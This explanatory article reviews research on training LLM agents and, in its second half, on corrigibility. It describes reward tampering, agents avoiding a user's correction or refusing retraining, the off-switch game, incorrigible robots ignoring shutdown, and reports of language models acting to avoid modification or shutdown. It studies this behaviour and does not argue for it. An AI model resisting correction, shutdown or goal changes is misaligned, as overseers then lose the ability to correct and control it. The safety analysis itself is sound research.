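Training raised accuracy by about 20 points when the patient answered and by 25 points when the patient revealed nothing. The agent therefore got better at guessing, and the patient's answers improved its accuracy by only about half as much as before. Belief consistency, a measure of how closely the agent stuck to its initial judgment, rose from 78.7 to 92.8. An agent whose first guess is right more often has less reason to change it, so this rise alone wouldn't show stubbornness. But the trained agent still got 39% of cases wrong, so it should have had plenty of use for the patient's answers.

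The exact figures are less certain than the direction of the result. In the paper's main results, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scores 39.00% on the same task before training and 50.50% after, so the trained model in the "Unknown" test may have come from a different run.

Zou and colleagues also prove that escape from the locked state is slow. Let I stand for how much an ideal reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, and C for how much the agent's own confidence moves towards the right answer. Apart from terms that are negligible when the learning rate η is small, one training update can change them by at most

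change in I ≤ η · α · C

change in C ≤ η · (β₁ · I + β₂ · C)

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants. If I and C are both close to zero, so are both limits. For example, suppose that the larger of the two can grow by at most 1% per update, and that it starts at a tenth of the level needed to leave the locked region. The agent then needs at least about 230 updates to get out. The theorem gives a minimum time and doesn't prove that an agent stays locked forever, although Zou and colleagues consider recovery unlikely without some extra signal.

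### Giving credit to single steps

That extra signal can be simple. In AREW, the remedy that Zou and colleagues propose, each question gets a mark of +1 if the reply contained new evidence and −1 if it didn't. Each update gets +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the right answer went up and −1 if it went down. The marks then adjust the advantage, which is the number that tells the training algorithm how much more or less likely to make a step:

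new advantage = old advantage + λ · u

For a step with a positive mark, u is 1 divided by the number of positive steps in the attempt. For a step with a negative mark, it is −1 divided by the number of negative steps. If two of an agent's five questions brought out new facts, those two get +1/2 each and the other three get −1/3 each. The adjustments add up to zero, so AREW moves credit from bad steps to good ones within an attempt without changing the attempt's overall reward. If every question in an attempt was useless, AREW changes nothing, because there are no good steps to receive credit.

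The table shows the Qwen2.5 model's scores on five of the seven tasks. "Ordinary training" uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with rewards only for final outcomes.

| Task | Untrained | Ordinary training | AREW on questions | AREW on questions and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two features per question | 15.00 | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 |
| Preferences, three features per question | 10.00 | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
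| Medical diagnosis | 39.00 | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 24.33 | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 13.33 | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains over ordinary training ranged from 0.4 to 66.7 points. Marking updates as well as questions gave the better result in 11 of 14 comparisons. Marking questions alone also improved updating, which is consistent with the idea that each skill had been limiting the other.

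The marks don't have to be perfect. In theory, the benefit is proportional to 2 × accuracy − 1, so marks that are right 80% of the time give 60% of the full effect, and random marks give none. The experimental results didn't follow this pattern closely. On the preference task with three features, AREW raised the score from 18.3 to 80.3. Reversing a tenth of the marks cut the score to 40.0, but reversing a fifth cut it only to 65.0. With half reversed, which makes the marks no better than random, the score was still 30.3. This suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. Training can also collapse if λ is too large.

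Marking the updates requires the right answer, which developers have during training but a deployed agent doesn't. The experiments also trained only small models. OpenAI's o4-mini, with no training on the task, scored 74.67 on medical diagnosis, so it is unclear how badly self-locking affects stronger agents. But o4-mini scored no higher than about 21 on the preference tasks.

### Cutting attempts short

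An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent whose beliefs drift so far from the truth that further questions stop helping. If the agent asks three good questions, misreads the third answer, asks twelve pointless questions, and fails, training lowers the probability of all fifteen questions, including the three good ones.

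Zou and colleagues measure drift by −log b, where b is the agent's confidence in the true answer. Drift is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, 0.7 when b is 1/2 and 4.6 when b is 1/100. Their main assumption is that once drift is large, the agent's updating errors grow at least in proportion to it. Beyond some point, these errors outweigh whatever a new answer could contribute, and on average the agent stops making progress. They call the range beyond that point the belief-trap region.

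A second theorem gives a condition under which the wasted steps turn the credit for an early good step negative. In the simplest case, the condition is

κ · ρ > Δ / L

where Δ is the number of steps between the good step and the trap, L is the number of wasted steps, ρ is the average fall in b at each wasted step, and κ is the least that the estimated value changes per unit of b. This looks impossible to satisfy if values lie between 0 and 1. Then κ is at most 1, and b can't fall by more than 1 in total, so κ · ρ · L is at most 1, while Δ is at least 1. The measurements are more convincing. In failed attempts on two tasks, early steps did tend to get negative credit, and cutting off the wasted steps reduced the effect.

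Their method, T3, therefore ends a training attempt as soon as it seems to be stuck. Nobody can observe the agent's true beliefs directly, so each task has its own sign of trouble. The table shows the results with PPO:

| Task | T3 ends the attempt when | PPO | PPO with T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a hidden number | a guess contradicts earlier feedback | 91.62 | 93.98 |
| Identify hidden circuits | three turns in a row rule out no candidates | 61.67 | 77.83 |
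| Explain a puzzling story | five replies in a row are "unknown" | 28.77 | 36.85 |
| Estimate a user's preferences | the estimate gets worse twice in a row | 42.00 | 49.00 |
| Recommend a film | the estimate gets worse twice in a row | 24.33 | 38.00 |

The gains were sometimes larger with other training algorithms, up to 41 points on film recommendations. Shorter attempts also reduced the text the agent generated in training by up to 34%.

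Part of the benefit comes simply from making attempts shorter. On the circuit task, randomly ending each turn's attempt with a probability of 10% raised the score by 7 points, compared with 16 for the proper rule. With a probability of 50%, the agent did very badly, scoring 13.17. On the preference task, random cuts about as frequent as the proper rule's raised the score by under 3 points, compared with 7 for the proper rule, so it also matters where the cuts fall.

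T3 may also have a drawback that these scores don't measure. If training always stops when the agent goes wrong, the agent gets little practice at recovering. A deployed agent will still go wrong sometimes and have to carry on.

### Correcting predictions without changing weights

AREW and T3 work only during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, instead correct predictions while the agent is at work. Their system, WorldEvolver, uses a language model as a separate world model, keeps all the weights fixed, and changes only what the world model reads. At each step:

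1. The agent drafts an action.
2. The world model predicts the result. Before it does, it reads what happened after the five most similar past actions, and a list of rules.
3. If the world model is confident enough, the agent sees the prediction. Otherwise it sees nothing.
4. The agent decides on its action. If this differs from the draft, the world model makes a new prediction for it.
5. The agent acts, and the system stores the situation, the action and the result.
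6. The system breaks the predicted and observed results into simple facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge". If they differ, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same mistake.

Step 4 ensures that the system compares each result with a prediction for the same action. Step 3 exists because wrong predictions can do harm. In a preliminary test, an agent chose worse actions with unreliable predictions than with none, and better ones with perfect predictions. Qian and colleagues had already found that agents often misuse even an accurate simulator.

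The system measures confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the world model gave to each word, or part of a word, in its prediction. One improbable word lowers the score a lot. If four words had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the confidence is the fourth root of their product, or 0.52. A wrong prediction still gets through if the world model gave its words high probabilities, and some companies don't reveal these probabilities for their models.

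Zhang and colleagues tested the predictions in ALFWorld, the household described in text, and ScienceWorld, which involves science experiments. The memory started empty and filled up as the test went on. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the environment's reply word for word:

| World model | Environment | No memory | Rules only | Past results only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
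| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 1.6 | 2.0 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ScienceWorld | 0.6 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | ALFWorld | 3.6 | 7.5 | 47.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | ScienceWorld | 0.4 | 2.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | ALFWorld | 2.7 | 6.7 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | ScienceWorld | 7.6 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

Past results account for most of the improvement. Adding rules to past results raised scores by less than 6 points in five of the six rows and by 17 in the other. Some of the gain must come from learning how the environment phrases its replies, since a prediction can be right in substance and still fail a word-for-word test. On a measure of similarity in meaning, Gemma-4-26B's ALFWorld predictions improved only from 68 to 80 out of 100.

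Better predictions made much less difference to how many tasks the agents completed. Zhang and colleagues tested two styles of agent on 134 tasks in ALFWorld and 90 in ScienceWorld. Each agent had five tries at each task, and a task counted as completed if any try succeeded. With Gemma-4-26B, WorldEvolver raised the number of completed tasks by 2 and 3 for the two styles in ALFWorld, and by 7 for each style in ScienceWorld. With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, the number rose by 2 and 3 in two of the four tests and fell by 4 and 2 in the others, and all of these changes could be due to chance. The stronger model could presumably already infer most results by itself.

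An experiment with memory resets also shows that prediction accuracy and task success are only loosely linked. When Zhang and colleagues emptied the agents' memory before each new task, word-for-word prediction accuracy fell from 52.9% to 43.9% in ALFWorld and from 51.6% to 20.7% in ScienceWorld, but the share of tasks completed fell by only about 1 percentage point. The agents did keep their memory across the five tries at each task. A wrong prediction matters only if it changes the agent's action and the agent can't correct the mistake after seeing the actual result.

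Neither environment changed during these tests, and WorldEvolver might adapt slowly if one did. It looks up past results by matching the words in actions, regardless of how old the results are, so it would keep using results from before a change. Each rule starts with a score of 1, which rises or falls by 1 divided by the number of rules whenever a result supports or contradicts it. With 20 rules, an outdated one would need 20 contradictions to reach zero and be dropped. However, people can read the rules and delete a bad one at once, which they cannot do with a belief stored in network weights.

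### Checking predicted research results against real experiments

WorldEvolver gets a real result after every action, but when each result costs hundreds of dollars, a system can get only a few. This is a problem for LM2LM, Lin and colleagues' system for proposing improvements to language models, because its rewards are another model's predictions, which become inaccurate without new experiments.

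New measurements again correct the predictor through its context. The predictor is GPT-6-sol with fixed weights, and it reads a list of experiments and their measured results. Lin and colleagues started the list with 100 experiments. Three times during training, they ran some of the agent's highest-rated new proposals and added the results, which brought the list to about 200 experiments.

In one case, the initial predictor predicted that a change to the training of NanoChat, a small language model, would bring a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on a standardized scale, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. With a fixed list, the share of the agent's NanoChat proposals that used the change rose from 30% to 79%. Once the list included the real result, the share fell to 8%.

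Lin and colleagues tested how often the predictor ranked the better of two proposals first. With the fixed list, its accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end, which is worse than guessing. With the growing list, its accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. That was low but enough to train on, though 39% of the agent's proposals for ordinary language models still made the model worse.

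The choice of experiments seems to matter. With the same number of real runs, the average gain fell from 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte to 14.8 when the extra 100 experiments were random ones that the predictor had from the start, and to 10.8 when they were picked at random from the agent's own proposals during training. Oddly, the agent's proposals were less useful than the random experiments, though some of the difference may be luck. On a family of models that neither the agent nor the predictor had records of, the agent's average gain was 53.7, against 20.2 for GPT-6-sol. But the agent beat GPT-6-sol in only 62.5% of comparisons, so a few very good proposals probably account for much of its lead.

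*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write programs for data-science competitions. Running each program takes up a machine for some time, so in the paper's method, WMRL, a copy of the untrained agent reads each program and predicts its score. The system actually runs about 10% of the groups of programs and uses the pairs of predicted and real scores to make two corrections.

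The first correction fits a curve from predicted scores to real ones and refits it as new pairs arrive. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 usually get 0.5, the agent's reward for such a program becomes 0.5. The curve can never slope downwards, so it can't reverse the order of two programs. If the predictor favours programs with long comments, it may give a bad program with long comments 0.8 and a good one without them 0.6, and the curve can't rank the good one higher. A predictor that had become worse than chance, like the one with the fixed list, would need a different correction.

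The second correction gives the real scores extra weight when the predictions are poor. Each real group counts for

1 + (current squared error) / (squared error at the end of a warm-up period)

as much as a predicted group. When the error is the same as at the end of the warm-up, real groups count double, and the 10% of groups that ran for real have 18% of the influence on training. For them to have half, the squared error would have to be eight times as large. Yang and colleagues say that WMRL falls back towards ordinary training when the predictor fails, but on these figures it does so only gradually.

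They prove that an uncorrected bias in the predictor limits how good the agent can become, however long it trains, and that the first correction makes this limit disappear over time under certain conditions. The table shows how their larger agent, with 9 billion parameters, did on competitions it hadn't trained on:

| Source of rewards | GPU-hours | Average percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
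| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions and some real runs, with both corrections | 349 | 21.6 |

When Yang and colleagues mixed in the same share of real runs without the corrections, the agent scored only 16.8, so a few real results helped little unless the system used them to correct the rest. With only the first correction, the agent scored 19.4, and with only the second, 18.0. On a second set of competitions, the full method scored 32.8, against 31.2 with real runs only. These leads over real runs are small, but the method cut computation by a factor of 3.4.

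WMRL runs whole groups of programs for real, including those that the predictor rates poorly. This can expose ideas that the predictor underrates, which LM2LM would miss because it chooses the top-rated proposals. An agent could also use real runs where it needs them most. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a system that predicts a machine-learning program's output, with a gate that determines when to run the program instead. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) examines whether such predictions help researchers choose experiments when they can run only a fixed number.

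## Agents that can predict how feedback will change their goals

So far, feedback has corrected what an agent believes about its environment. People can also use feedback to correct what the agent pursues. For example, a developer may notice that a delivery robot earns points for parcels left at the wrong door, and rewrite its reward function, the rule that turns each state into a reward. An agent with a good enough world model could predict such a change and its effects. This prediction can alter its plans:

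1. The planner scores every rollout by the agent's present goals.
2. The model predicts that a certain action will lead people to change those goals.
3. It also predicts that the agent will then pursue the new goals and do less for the present ones.
4. The planner therefore rates the action lower.

An agent doesn't need a survival instinct or a dislike of change to have a reason to keep its goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually its current one. Switching could lead to more paperclips in some cases, such as when a more powerful AI gives it an ultimatum.

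### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. Each object in the goal area earns the agent +1 or −1, depending on settings that the agent can change by stepping on certain tiles. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

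Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and only the final contents of the goal area count. For each plan, the table compares the reward the agent would receive with the plan's score under the agent's current settings.

| Present settings | Plan | Reward received | Score by present settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Bring the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Change the setting for rocks, then bring everything | 3 | −1 |
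| Wrong (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | Avoid the user and bring the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Pass the user, then bring the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Change the setting for diamonds, then bring everything | 3 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximizes the reward it receives, so it changes the settings and collects 3 points. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering. An agent that scores plans by its present settings doesn't tamper. It brings the diamond as intended if those settings are correct, but avoids the user and brings the rocks if they are wrong. Tampering and a needed correction both lower a plan's score under the present settings, so the agent has no reason to treat them differently.

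### Optimizing the current reward function

At time k, an ordinary agent chooses actions to maximize

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where the sum is over future time steps t, Sₜ is the state, and Θₜ stands for the reward settings in force at that time. An agent that optimizes its current reward function maximizes

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

so it judges every future state by the settings it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proves that an agent that judges changes to its goals in this way won't choose to make any.

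The formula doesn't specify what the agent assumes about its own later actions. If its settings change at step 5, it will use the new settings to choose its actions from then on. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that plans for this TI-considering (TI stands for time inconsistency). Such an agent works backwards from the last step, predicting what it would do later under each possible setting. The agent in the table that avoids the user is TI-considering. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

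A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will always choose by its present settings. It has no reason to avoid the user, because its plan assumes that passing the user won't affect what it does next. In the grid, it starts out valuing rocks, passes the user on its way, and then brings the diamond. But it has no reason to protect correct settings from accidental changes either. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to prevent accidental changes or to let the user make deliberate ones.

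An agent may be TI-considering or TI-ignoring without anyone having chosen that property. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will always take the best-rated action next, while SARSA, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes. If a person overrides that action, SARSA's estimate is directly affected. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring and some versions of SARSA TI-considering.

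The results for both designs require that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, for example, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea into a practical training method. When a reward differs enough from the agent's prediction, the method does the following:

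1. It makes two copies of the agent's networks and trains one with the new transition and one without it.
2. It scores the two resulting policies with the agent's current estimates of reward and value.
3. It adds the transition to the replay buffer only if training on it doesn't lower the score.

On seven simulated tasks with loopholes in their rewards, these agents did about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. But freezing the reward model after initial training worked just as well on five of the seven. Most of the tests also scored the policies in the true environment instead of a learned world model.

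The method needs initial data in which the loophole is never exploited, and Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. They prove that if the agent's estimates of the intended return are never off by more than ε, it won't reject a transition that would improve the true result by more than 2ε. In the table, the two rocks score 2 under the wrong settings, but their true value is −2, so ε is at least 4. The guarantee therefore covers only improvements of more than 8 points, which excludes the user's correction because it would add only 3.

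### When the correction is to the world model

The forum post *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* applies similar reasoning to the world model. It argues that a planner maximizes reward in its model, not in reality, so an agent might refuse to take over its own reward signal if its model predicts that doing so would defeat its present goals. The agent might also refuse to repair its model, even if it could predict that the model was inaccurate.

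Suppose the delivery robot could decide whether engineers retrain its model on the ramp's new surface. It predicts that after retraining it would take the ramp instead of the corridor. Under its present model, the ramp is worth −14.5 and the corridor −5. The robot therefore expects to lose 9.5 points per wet trip if it is retrained, although it would really gain 2. This gives it a reason to refuse the new evidence, whereas in the earlier cases of self-confirming beliefs it never encountered the evidence.

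Everitt and colleagues find a related incentive in agents whose rewards depend on their internal beliefs. Retraining can change how a network represents a belief. For example, a network might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A fixed reward function that takes these numbers as input would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent, unlike a TI-ignoring one, may therefore have a reason to preserve its predictive model.

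These arguments matter most for an agent that can influence whether its model changes. In PETS and Dreamer, training runs automatically and the planner does not control it. People and companies do succeed with imperfect models by trying things and learning from the results, as one commenter on the forum post objects, but this depends on them continuing to revise their models.

The ramp example also assumes that the robot treats its estimate as certain. A robot that thought the surface might have changed could expect retraining to help, because new data would change its route only if the ramp turned out to be good. This is another example of the value of information, which the main proposal for making agents accept correction applies to goals.

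### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot that tries to do what a person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can immediately take an action worth U to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to allow the action or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. The advantage of waiting over the better of those two options is

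Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

where E is an average and P a probability. The advantage is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. Being switched off then tells the robot that the action was bad, so it has no reason to resist.

For example, suppose the action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −20 if they don't. The last column shows how often the person can make the wrong decision, in either direction, before waiting becomes worse than acting.

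| Robot's confidence that the person wants the action | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a rational person | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A completely confident robot gains nothing by waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that waiting is never the best choice for such a robot if the person makes errors.

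When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the probability that the person allows the action increases with U, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is less certain and the person's decisions depend more on U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the normal distribution and the original model of human error as typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error.

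Sometimes the robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Designers also can't make a robot safe and useful just by making it more uncertain about what people want, because a robot with little idea of that can't choose a good action to propose.

In this game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might prefer to keep running, learn from those, and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as dependent on both where the agent gets its information and how well calibrated it is.

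### Uncertainty that leaves out the mistake

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong things. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe option is worth 1 to the person, while a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The robot doesn't know the risky option's value, but can learn about it from the person's instructions.

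There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the risky option at 2 or 54. The robot doesn't know that this error is possible. A robot with the error always takes the risky option, because it seems better than the safe one in both cases. It also ignores an instruction to shut down, because it values shutting down at 0 and, although it is still uncertain, every possibility it considers is better than that.

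The true value is −50 in half of these cases, or 5% overall, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the person would do better not to use the robot. Carey points out that wrong initial beliefs (a wrong prior) can cause the same problem. More instructions won't necessarily help, because a robot with a faulty reward function or prior may misinterpret them.

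If the robot is instead hard-coded to obey shutdown instructions, the person can get an expected value of 0.9 by asking for the safe option and shutting the robot down if it does anything else. But a planning robot that predicts a shutdown may still have a reason to avoid situations where the person can order one. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, and goals that give the robot no incentive to remove or bypass it.

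A robot with a faulty world model can also pass a check on its understanding. One proposed safeguard has the robot follow instructions at first and act on its own only if it has predicted them accurately. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the check, and then always takes the bad action.

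### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a goal that doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain about what people want. The agent may accept or refuse a goal update from an authorized channel, and refusing costs nothing. Its reward for an action a is

Q(a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates

Q(a, refuse) if it refuses them

where Q is the action's predicted value under the original goal if the agent refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and doesn't count later rewards. Suppose the direct route to a target has a Q of 10, a detour that would prevent an update has a Q of 9, and δ is 0.1. The best choice is then the direct route with updates accepted, for a reward of 10.1.

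Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with this goal accepts updates and performs no worse before they arrive. But developers still have to train an agent to pursue this goal, and an agent that accepts correction may do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

### How much of this is theory

Most of these results describe idealized agents with definite goals and accurate predictions of their own future behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under its assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent predicts its own later choices and uses those predictions to plan, much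 like the TI-considering agents of Everitt and colleagues. The world models in robots and game-playing programs usually predict images, movements or rewards, not how training will change the agent.

Language models are more likely to meet this condition because they can read about how developers train them. Hudson cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 as growing evidence that language models may sometimes act to avoid modification or shutdown. This behaviour fits the argument, but the models could also be imitating text about AI systems that resist control, without planning over future goals.
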